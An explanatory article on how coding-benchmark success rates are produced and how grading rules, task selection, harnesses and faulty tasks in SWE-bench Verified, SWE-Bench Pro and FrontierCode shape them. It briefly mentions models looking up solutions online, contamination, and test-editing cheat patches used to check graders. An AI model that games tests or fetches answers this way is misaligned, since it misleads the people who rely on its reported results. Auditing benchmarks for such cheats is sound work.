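# Reading success rates on coding benchmarks: real capability, flawed tasks, saturation and leaderboard gaps

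## How coding benchmarks turn generated programs into a success rate

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems and a procedure for grading the programs that an AI model writes to solve them. The success rate is the percentage of problems that the model solves under that procedure. AI companies publish these rates when they release a model, and many of their customers use them to choose between models. A success rate covers only the problems in the benchmark, so it isn't necessarily the share of programming work that a model can do.

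Results from late 2026 make that reading hard to defend. On the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic reports that the model, launched in November, has the best score in its comparison on a benchmark called FrontierCode 2.0, at 49.1%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models on a repaired version of an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and the top two solved 99.4% and 99.1% of it. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro but scored 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0, according to Anthropic's table.

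The percentages measure different things, which explains part of the puzzle. The 99.1% is the share of tasks solved. FrontierCode's figure is a weighted score over many grading criteria, with zero for any solution that fails a blocking one, according to *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the announcement by Cognition, which built the benchmark. But most of the puzzle remains, and neither number is much use as a measure of ability until the reader knows what the tasks were, how the grader judged solutions, what software the model ran in and how many attempts it had.

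### One task, from the issue to the grade

Each task in a coding benchmark has an instruction, a starting point such as a codebase, and a way of grading the result. Most later coding benchmarks copy the format of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which built its tasks from the public history of software projects on GitHub. On GitHub, a user who finds a bug or wants a feature writes an "issue". A developer responds with a "pull request", which is a proposed change to the code, and often adds tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works as intended. If the maintainers merge the change and its tests, the project's history contains all the parts of a task.

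SWE-bench draws its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a merged pull request that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. The tests for each candidate were run before and after the developer's fix, and a candidate was kept only if it installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing.

One of them, sphinx-8713, concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue was a complaint that a Sphinx extension did not format the heading "Other Parameters" properly when a certain setting was on. The researchers tested SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for this kind of work. They gave it the issue text and code from the repository as it stood before the fix. The average codebase in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines, far more than a 2023 model could take in, so for this run they supplied only the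 files that the developers changed in the fix. The input did not include the tests or the reference solution, which is the known correct change (called the gold patch in many papers). Here, that was the fix that the project merged.

SWE-Llama had to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. It found and changed the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on, while the developers' fix checked the setting first.

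To grade a patch, the benchmark's software restores the codebase to its state before the fix, applies the patch and runs the hidden tests, so called because the model never sees them. They come in two sets:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once somebody has fixed the issue. An average task has about nine, though the average owes a lot to a few tasks with very many.
- Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, already pass on the old code and must go on passing, as a check that the patch has not broken something else. The median task has 51 additional tests for this purpose.

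The task counts as solved only if the patch applies and all of these tests pass. On sphinx-8713, SWE-Llama's patch failed a test that generated documentation with the setting off and compared it with the expected text. The patch may well have fixed the case the user complained about, but SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so the task counted as a failure.

Coding benchmarks run tests even when they have a reference solution, because a correct program can look nothing like that solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, compared generated programs with reference solutions using BLEU, a standard measure of textual similarity, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

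Tests can themselves be wrong or incomplete. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A false failure is a correct solution that the grader rejects, and a false pass is a wrong or incomplete solution that it accepts. A task is faulty if it can produce either error.

### The system behind a score

SWE-Llama wrote its patch in one pass from preselected files. Current models work as agents, which means they search the codebase, run commands, look at the output and revise, often over many rounds. They need a harness (also called a scaffold) to do this, which is the software that gives a model tools, runs its commands and sets its limits.

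*SWE-bench Verified*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, describes one such harness in detail. Epoch gives each model a short prompt with the issue, a tool for running commands and two tools for editing files. The model may use up to 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), not counting cached text. It has no network access, and Epoch deletes the project's history after the issue, which contains the human fix. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded the harness, the environments and the token limits, and scores rose significantly although the benchmark's problems had not changed.

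*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives examples of how much the harness can change a model's score. A custom harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 from 62.3% to 70.2%. One version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% with Brand and Denain's own tooling, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness.

The number of tasks can vary between runs of the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500, but Epoch runs 484 of them because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Leaving out 16 tasks could shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Epoch expects the real effect to be far smaller.

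Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before and between actions, with labels such as "high", "xhigh" and "max". An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, while a proprietary model is available only through its owner. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is open-weight, and Cognition trained it further to make the coding model it presents in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

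Harness and reasoning effort both affect the result, so Dan and colleagues report scores per system, meaning a model together with its harness and reasoning effort. Each row on a leaderboard measures a system, even when it is listed under only the model's name.

Effort cannot explain the gap between Fable 5.1's two scores, since the model scored 99.1% at "high" and 32.4% at the higher "xhigh" setting. A different harness might account for some of the 67-point gap, but the largest harness effect in Brand and Denain's examples is about 25 points. Most of the gap has to come from the tasks and the scoring method.

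### Four ways to count successes

The simplest summary of a set of grades is the pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader accepts. With one attempt per task, this is the share of tasks solved. For example, Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, a pass rate of 99.4%.

Models do not produce the same program every time, however, so an evaluator may give them several attempts at each task. There are then three common ways to report the outcome:

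- Success in at least one of *k* attempts, usually written pass@k.
- Success in all *k* attempts, sometimes written pass^k.
- The mean over repeated runs, in which the evaluator goes through the whole benchmark several times and averages the scores.

A company could truthfully advertise very different success rates for the same model, depending on whether it reports the average over repeated runs, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, or the share solved in all five. Suppose a model solves every task with probability 0.5, and each attempt is independent. Its average will be about 50%. The chance that all five attempts at a task fail is 0.5 to the fifth power, or 1 in 32, so the model solves about 97% of tasks at least once. The chance that all five succeed is also 1 in 32, so it solves about 3% of tasks every time.

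Pass@k is relevant when a person or an automated check can pick out a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues had a model, Codex-S, write 100 programs for each task, and for 77.5% of tasks at least one was correct. When they submitted only the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability, the figure fell to 44.5%. For work that nobody reviews, success in all *k* attempts is closer to what a user would care about.

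Pass@k also takes some care to estimate. Chen and colleagues generated *n* = 200 programs per task, counted the number *c* that passed, and computed for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* programs drawn at random from the *n* are all failures. If 3 of 10 attempts pass and *k* is 5, it equals 21/252, and pass@5 comes to 91.7%. The obvious shortcut is to take the observed rate of 30% and compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 83.2%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low.

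The 97% and 3% above assume that attempts at a task succeed or fail independently, which is not true of any real benchmark. Attempts at one task share an instruction, code, gaps in the model's knowledge and, if the task is faulty, bad tests, so a failure on the first attempt is a reason to expect failure on the second. In other words, each task has its own odds, and these differ enormously. Chen and colleagues print three of their tasks with the probability that one program from their model Codex passes: 0.9 for adding one to each number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of letters.

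How much this matters is clear from three imaginary models, all with a mean of 50%:

| Odds of success on a single attempt | Mean over runs | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.9 on half the tasks, 0.1 on the rest | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real models are far from the first row. Codex solved 28.8% of its tasks with one attempt each. If it had a 28.8% chance of solving every task, 100 attempts per task would have solved practically all of them, but they solved 70.2%.

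Real models are not in the last row either, because luck also plays a large part. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses each. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. About 65% was variation between runs on the same task, which is the reason to average over several runs when the budget allows.

### From HumanEval to FrontierCode

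Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, wrote the 164 tasks of HumanEval (2021) by hand. Each task asks for one short Python function and comes with about eight tests. SWE-bench (2023) instead uses issues from real projects, and the best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. Some of the failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company created SWE-bench Verified (2024) by having 1,699 of the tasks each reviewed by three software engineers and keeping 500. Brand and Denain report that the reviewers judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the 500 tasks kept in under an hour.

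OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the 500 tasks in February 2026, when top scores had passed 80%. It cited faulty tests and contamination, which occurs when benchmark tasks or their solutions appear in a model's training data. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro (2025), which has 731 public tasks in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, with longer instructions and fixes that often span several files. Top scores on the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro are now close to saturation, the point at which they are so near the reachable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates the best systems. The newest benchmarks rely less on a project's existing history. For FrontierCode 2.0 (2026), Cognition worked with more than 20 open-source developers, who each spent over 40 hours per task on code they maintain. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change in the original pull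 request.

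## What the scoring rule and the choice of tasks do to a score

Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 depends partly on how Cognition chose to award points and which tasks it included. Equally defensible choices could have given the same model a much higher or lower score.

### FrontierCode's rubric and its blockers

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, set out to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge a model's change. Correct behaviour is not enough for that, because maintainers also turn down changes that are hard to read, touch unrelated files or come without proper tests. Each task therefore has a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria drawn up by a maintainer of the project. The criteria rely on several kinds of check:

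- Hidden tests check what the code does. Correct solutions to an open-ended task may use different function names or error messages, so for complex tasks a language model first adapts the tests to the solution's details.
- Commands check that the code still builds and follows the project's formatting rules.
- The grader runs the tests that the model itself wrote on the original, unfixed code, where they must fail. A test that passes there cannot have detected the problem.
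- Scope checks limit which files a solution may change and how many lines it may add. Some use a language model to check, for example, that a change stays inside one function.
- For qualities such as readability, a language model reviews the change against written instructions and gives it a score, which must reach a threshold.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a criterion that, if failed, would make a maintainer refuse the change, and it can concern speed or scope as well as correctness. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets.

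One of the tasks shows how strict this can be. It concerns jsonschema, a C++ project, and the instruction is to write a function that prints warnings and to use it for every warning in the codebase. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the other lines directly. The user sees exactly the same text either way. But if a developer later changed where the function sends its output, the first line of the warning would go to one place and the rest to another. A blocker required the whole message to go through the function, so Opus 4.8 failed. Tests of the program's output could not have told its version from the maintainer's. (Whether a grader may insist on something that the instruction leaves unsaid is a separate dispute.)

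Among solutions that meet every blocker, the weights make little difference to the score. Digital Applied (2026) reproduces figures from the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. On the 50 hardest tasks in FrontierCode's first version, Fable 5 had a pass rate of 30.2% and a score of 29.3%. Its average passing solution therefore earned 97% of the weight (the score divided by the pass rate). The figure is 92% for Opus 4.8 (pass rate 14.5%, score 13.4%) and 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (6.4% and 5.7%). So a FrontierCode score is close to a pass rate, with a small deduction for quality. It can't be higher than the pass rate, so Fable 5.2 must have met every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts.

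The number of blockers matters much more. Cognition put 43% more of them into the tasks of FrontierCode 2.0. If a task has seven independent blockers and a model meets each with probability 0.93, it meets all seven 0.93⁷ = 60% of the time. With three more such blockers, an increase of 43%, the pass rate falls to 0.93¹⁰ = 48%, even though the model writes the same code. Real blockers tend to fail together, which makes the drop smaller, but the pass rate still falls.

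### Partial credit in ExpertCrowd-SWE

A solution that fails a blocker can still earn some credit. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 tasks written by engineers from Toptal, a talent network. Each engineer wrote both a request for a change to a codebase they knew well and the reference solution, so no project's public history contains the answer. The median request is only 148 words long, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

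Each task's author also wrote its grader, which typically has about ten criteria. Almost all of them are automated checks of what the code does, and criteria that a language model judges carry 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight. A task could enter the benchmark only if its reference solution scored exactly 1 and both the untouched codebase and a change that only added a comment scored 0. For many tasks, the engineers also tested the grader on other solutions, including valid alternatives (35 tasks) and deliberate cheats, such as a patch that edits the tests (30 tasks).

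Besides weighted criteria and blockers, 14 of the tasks have gates. A gate is a condition that carries no weight but must hold, for example that the model has left the project's own tests alone. Write *cᵢ* for the result on criterion *i*, between 0 and 1, and *wᵢ* for its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The score of a run is then

- 0, if any gate fails;
- the smaller of Σ*wᵢcᵢ* and a cap *κ*, if the gates hold but a blocker fails;
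- Σ*wᵢcᵢ*, if the gates and the blockers all hold.

The cap is always below 1, and 0.60 is one value that Vrdoljak and colleagues give as an example.

Take a task with ten criteria of equal weight and a solution that meets nine of them. The one it misses is a blocker. The same program then gets very different grades:

| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted criteria only | 0.90 |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, with a cap of 0.60 | 0.60 |
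| FrontierCode | 0 |
| Pass/fail | Fail |

The cap lowers a run's score only if the run would otherwise have scored above it, so it mostly affects strong models. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. Caps lowered the score in 7.8% of the runs, and gates set another 2.3% to zero. Without either rule, the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, would have scored 71.0% instead of 67.3%. FrontierCode's rule would have lowered the model's score further, because 62 of its 500 runs, about one in eight, had their scores capped, and all of these would have scored zero.

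Partial credit has the opposite effect on how a headline number reads. Four of the seven models (Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and Gemini 3.8 Flash) scored between 32% and 40% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs earned full credit. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, which looks like nearly half, and earned full credit in 8.6% of its runs. A reader who took 46.5% as the share of requests that the model completed would be badly wrong. (Full credit is a stricter standard than meeting every blocker, since it includes the minor criteria, so the 8.6% is not comparable with a FrontierCode pass rate either.)

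Vrdoljak and colleagues chose partial credit partly because of these low figures. Under pass/fail scoring, the four weaker models would all have scored between 1% and 4%, whereas partial credit puts Gemini clearly ahead of the other three. That is a good reason to use partial credit for ranking models, but the full-credit figure better shows how often someone can use a model's work as it stands.

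### Why builders pick tasks that models sometimes fail

Tasks that every model solves, or that no model solves, don't help to rank the models because they add the same amount to every score. Tasks with a success rate around 50% help most.

Suppose one system has twice the odds of success of another on every task. Where the weaker system succeeds 50% of the time (odds of 1 to 1), the stronger one succeeds 67% of the time (2 to 1), a gap of 17 points. Where the weaker system succeeds 90% of the time (9 to 1), the stronger one succeeds about 95% of the time (18 to 1), a gap of about 5 points. At 99%, the gap is half a point.

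Random variation also shrinks near the extremes, but not fast enough to make up for this. For a small difference in ability, the number of tasks needed to detect it is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. A benchmark on which models succeed 90% of the time needs 2.8 times as many tasks as one at 50%, and one at 99% needs about 25 times as many. Good tasks take a lot of work to make (more than 40 hours each for FrontierCode), so builders have a strong reason to drop the easy ones.

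FrontierCode's first version shows how task difficulty affects a score. Lu and colleagues divided its 150 tasks into nested subsets: Extended is the full set, Main is the hardest 100, and Diamond is the hardest 50. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8, then the best model on the benchmark, scored 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. The model and rubrics were the same throughout, so Cognition's choice of which subset to put in the headline could change the reported score nearly fourfold.

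Because the subsets are nested, a little arithmetic gives the score on each third of the benchmark. For the 50 tasks that are in Main but not in Diamond, Opus 4.8's score was (100 × 34.3 − 50 × 13.4) / 50 = 55.2%. The table does the same for Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time:

| 50 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest (Diamond) | 13% | 4% | 10 |
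| Middle (rest of Main) | 55% | 28% | 27 |
| Easiest (rest of Extended) | 87% | 79% | 8 |

These figures are approximate because Lu and colleagues rounded Kimi's scores on the larger subsets, and a model's best reasoning effort may differ between subsets. Still, the pattern matches the calculation above. The middle third separates the two models about three times as well as the easiest or hardest third.

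### Selecting on the failures of particular models

Benchmark builders usually try tasks out on existing models to find ones of the right difficulty. The engineers who wrote ExpertCrowd-SWE's tasks ran each one five times on Claude Opus 5 while building it, and Vrdoljak and colleagues then selected the final 100 for difficulty against current frontier models. The seven models' mean score on these tasks is 45.1%. The task with the highest success rate averages 69.5% across the models, so no task is easy for all of them. A different selection from the same engineers' work could have produced a mean of 30% or 70%, so the mean doesn't show how much of an engineer's ordinary work these models can do.

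Selection lowers every model's score to some extent, but usually not equally, which can distort a ranking. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good. Each has a 0.9 chance of success on half of the candidate tasks and a 0.1 chance on the other half, but which tasks are hard for A is unrelated to which are hard for B. The benchmark's builder runs A once on every candidate task and keeps the ones it fails.

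Nine in ten of the kept tasks will be hard for A. When the builder runs A again on the finished benchmark, A will score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. B will score 50%, because the selection did not depend on B's weaknesses. The benchmark shows a gap of 32 points between two models of equal ability.

If exactly the same tasks were hard for A and B, both would score 18% and the comparison would be fair. For real models, the hard tasks partly overlap. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the task scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a correlation of 0.42. If A's and B's task scores had the same correlation, A would still score 18% and B would score about 37%.

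The same effect can look like progress. Model A failed all of the kept tasks on the first run and solved 18% of them on the second, though it had not changed. A successor no better than model A would also score 18% or more, and its developer could present this as a gain on tasks the previous generation had failed.

How much this distorts a real leaderboard depends on which models the builders used to select tasks. If tasks for ExpertCrowd-SWE were chosen largely because Opus 5 failed them, that probably also lowered the score of the closely related Opus 5.5, which still came first. Lu and colleagues call Diamond the 50 hardest tasks but don't explain how they measured difficulty. If they ranked tasks by the scores of the models on their leaderboard, some of the gap between 13.4% and 51.8% comes from bad luck on particular tasks, and fresh runs would raise Diamond scores a little.

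### How FrontierCode's revisions moved the scores

Builders can also change their decisions after publication. Cognition published FrontierCode on June 8, 2026, and one month later it was reporting scores on a revised version, 1.1. On the 100 tasks of Main, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) gives Opus 4.8 a score of 46.5%, up from 34.3% on the first version, and GPT-5.5 a score of 43.0%, up from 25.5%. Neither model had changed, but both scores rose and the gap between them shrank from 8.8 points to 3.5.

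Pan and colleagues label their figures as pass rates, which are slightly higher than scores, but that difference can't explain the rise. If Opus 4.8's passing solutions earned 92% of the weight on Main, as they did on Diamond, its original pass rate was about 37%, still nine points below 46.5%.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version reports results on Main and Extended only. It also distinguishes legitimate internet use from looking up the solution, and runs flagged for the latter score zero. This rule cannot by itself have raised scores, but changes to the tasks, criteria or harnesses could have, as could wider internet access. The scores alone do not show which of these was responsible.

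FrontierCode 2.0, in October, by contrast lowered scores. Besides adding blockers, Cognition took tasks from 55% more repositories and made them larger. The average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1. All eight models for which Cognition lists both scores did worse on the new version, by 9 to 27 points.

On version 1.1 of the benchmark, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6%, 8 points more than Opus 4.8. Someone who ignored the benchmark's version numbers would see Opus 4.8 at 46.5% in July and Opus 5.5 at 45.5% in October, and might conclude that Anthropic's models had stopped improving.

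### Questions to ask of a headline percentage

- Does the number count completed tasks or partial credit? If it is partial credit, the share of runs with full credit is worth looking up.
- What happens to a solution that is nearly right? The answer may be a small deduction, a cap or a zero.
- Which version and subset does the number come from? "FrontierCode" alone is not enough to identify a score.
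- How did the builders choose the tasks, and did they use any of the models in the comparison to do it?
- Which runs count? Lu and colleagues ran every model five times at each reasoning effort and reported the effort with the best average. This gave GPT-5.5 6.3% on Diamond, against the 5.7% at "xhigh" effort in Anthropic's figures. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any run that hit the limit on steps or output length, including 27 runs of Claude Opus 5.5. If each of those had counted as a zero in place of an average run, the model's score would have been about 3.6 points lower.
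- Does the builder have a model in the race? Cognition announced its own SWE-2 with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. That is a reason to look for results on benchmarks from other organisations, though not evidence of a rigged test: when Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 seven weeks later, SWE-2 scored 23.9% on it.

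## Sorting failures into model errors and faulty tasks

When a model fails a task, either its program is wrong or the grader has rejected a correct one. This distinction matters more as models improve, because faulty tasks make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject every correct solution. Those tasks account for 14% of the 70 failures of a model that scores 30%, but two-thirds of the 15 failures of a model that scores 85%. Better programming could raise the second model's score by at most 5 points, to 90%.

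### The steps of an audit

Auditors generally follow five steps to find failures caused by faulty tasks. The task pylint-4551, an example from OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, shows what they look for.

1. Collect repeated failures. A single failure is weak evidence, because attempts at the same task vary so much. A task that a strong model fails again and again, or that several strong models fail, is a better suspect.
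2. Compare the instruction, the hidden tests and the reference solution. In pylint-4551, a user asks for a diagram-drawing tool to take account of Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import that function by name. The issue never mentions it. A model that puts the same logic anywhere else gets an import error, and the tests stop before they have looked at a single diagram.
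3. Have several engineers judge the task independently. Whether a requirement is missing or merely implied is often a matter of opinion, so one reader's verdict isn't enough.
4. Repair the task or drop it. An auditor could repair pylint-4551 by putting the function's name into the instruction, or by rewriting the tests so that they check only the diagrams.
5. Run the models again. If only the tests have changed, the auditor can regrade the old patches. If the instruction has changed, the models need a fresh attempt, since they may now write something different.

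An audit that starts from failures will mostly find false failures, where a task rejects a correct solution. It will seldom flag tasks with weak tests, because those tasks accept wrong solutions, so auditors need other methods to find them.

### The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified

To find tasks that might be faulty, OpenAI ran o3, one of its older models, 64 times on the benchmark and picked out the 138 of 500 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these, and another team checked every problem they raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

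The number of tasks in each group follows from OpenAI's percentages:

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

Pylint-4551 belongs in the top row. OpenAI's example for the row below it is sympy-18199, from a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user noticed that the library's function for solving equations of the form *xⁿ* = *a* mod *p* misses the root *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also addressed two other issues with the same function. The task description mentions only the missing root, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI's models often fixed the missing root but failed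 the tests for the other two issues.

OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, which is 59.4% of the tasks it audited and 16% of the whole benchmark. The 16% is a lower bound, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Those tasks are unlikely to have nearly as high a rate of false failures, because o3 solved them consistently, which means their tests accept at least the kind of solution that o3 writes.

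How much the 82 faulty tasks distort a score depends on how many of them the model passed. When OpenAI published its audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, or about 404 of the 500 tasks. If that system failed all 82 faulty tasks, it solved 404 of the other 418, or 97%. If it passed all 82, it solved only 322 of the 418, or 77%. The true rate lies between these two figures, and the size of the distortion will differ from model to model because some faulty tasks can still be passed. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which the company took as a sign that the answers had been in the model's training data. Adding the same 16 points to every score would therefore not correct a leaderboard.

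### Why an earlier estimate was lower

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard at the time had solved, examined 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. Extending it to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved gave 10%.

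Brand and Denain disagree with OpenAI mainly about how many suspect tasks are really faulty. At their rate, OpenAI's 138 suspects would include 48 faulty tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is within the range they gave. The small sample doesn't quite explain the difference, because 14 faulty tasks out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 22% to 50%, and OpenAI found 59.4%. If anything, Brand and Denain should have found the higher rate, since they examined only tasks that every top system had failed.

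They say they aimed for an upper bound, and they counted one task as faulty because its issue mentioned only negative hours while its tests also checked negative minutes. A likelier explanation than leniency is that more reviewers notice more faults. Three engineers had passed each of these tasks when OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but six or more engineers later found serious problems in 82 of them. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark still mentions the 5% to 10% estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

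### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After its February audit, OpenAI recommended using SWE-Bench Pro instead. Over eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

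- AI agents investigated each task with access to its codebase, where they could run the tests and look at how similar code in the project behaved. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This route found 200 faulty tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They had to form an opinion from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis. This route found 249 faulty tasks, or 34.1%.

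One faulty task is to write the entries of a table of contents. The instruction specifies the exact format, and its examples begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two. A model that follows the instruction exactly will fail, so a model that passes either ignored the examples or had prior information about the expected output.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty. Models can still pass faulty tasks, so this does not mean that the benchmark understates every model by 30 points. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it must have passed at least a third of the faulty tasks. Some tasks are faulty because they are too easy to pass. The engineers most often complained that the tests cover too little of the requested change, a problem they found in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents found in 4.1%.

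OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It attributes the benchmark's faults to the source of its tasks. Developers write issues and pull requests for one another, often in the middle of a long discussion, and they write tests to check one particular change, so none of this material had to make sense to an outsider who sees only the issue.

### Demanding proof that a task is faulty

The agents and the engineers disagreed about dozens of tasks, as one would expect when the verdict depends on what a reader finds reasonable. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses a stricter standard in its audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. A suspected flaw counts only if running code confirms it. To show that a task rejects correct solutions, an AI agent has to produce a specific alternative fix and run the tests to confirm that they reject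 it.

Even by this standard, 1,091 of the 2,265 tasks (48%) rejected correct solutions. The audit used one agent based on a Claude model and one based on a GPT model, and the two agreed on 963 of the 1,091. They could disagree about the rest because running the tests proves only that the tests reject a fix, and somebody still has to decide whether the fix was correct.

These tasks were difficult to repair, and the auditors accepted only 184 of 588 attempts. They usually tried to add the missing requirement to the instruction without revealing the solution. They accepted a repair only if two models found that it did not reveal the solution and the task then passed the whole audit again.

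### How engineers repaired SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues completed this process for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of them work at Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark. After early rounds of repairs, they searched all 731 tasks for remaining faults in two ways. First, an AI agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution, without running anything, and this led to flags on 161 tasks. Second, they ran four systems on every task and had a language model read each failed attempt and decide whether the model or the task was at fault. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first search had not flagged. Running the tasks can reveal a missing requirement that is hard to notice by reading, because a capable model may write a sensible solution that still fails.

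Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. Under their rule, an instruction must state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but must not say how to implement it. They never changed a test to fit an instruction. If the tests were at fault, they usually dropped the task. They also rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often because the agent had wrongly reported that an instruction gave away the solution.

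A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from each rewritten instruction alone. The instruction went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This blind re-implementation is a stronger check than a second opinion, because an engineer who has read the reference solution can easily overlook what the instruction omits.

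After a final review of the whole set, Dan and colleagues had repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89. That left 642 tasks in the new version, SWE-Bench Pro V2. They sorted the faults as follows, counting each task once:

| Fault | Repaired | Dropped | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading software or environment is defective | 228 | 19 | False failures |
| The tests require something that the instruction never states | 119 | 22 | False failures |
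| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | False failures |
| The instruction gives away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | False passes |
| Other | 15 | 6 | |
| Total | 391 | 89 | |

Together, the repaired and dropped tasks make up 480 of 731, or 66%, compared with OpenAI's 30%. For about half of the 480, though, only the grading files changed. In many of these, the grader used to run the tests for an entire codebase and now runs only those for the relevant part. This prevents crashes and timeouts, but it doesn't mean that every earlier grade on those tasks was wrong. Excluding the top row leaves 233 tasks, or 32% of the benchmark, which is within OpenAI's range of 27% to 34%.

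OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with SWE-Bench Pro. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its launch announcement from the same month as the audit, reports that its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 64.6% on the benchmark, well behind the 80% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Scale AI had no such reason to fault its own benchmark, so the similar totals make OpenAI's finding more credible, even though the two lists may not contain the same tasks.

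### How far the scores rose

Claude Opus 5 has the top score on V2, at 99.4%, and each of the 642 tasks is solved by at least one of the frontier systems. So the set no longer contains tasks that reject every solution.

Two models have published scores on both versions. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 64.6% in OpenAI's announcement to 95.5% on V2, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra went from 63.4% to 92.4%. The harness, reasoning effort and time limit may differ between the two sets of results, so the gains of 31 and 29 points may not be due entirely to the repairs.

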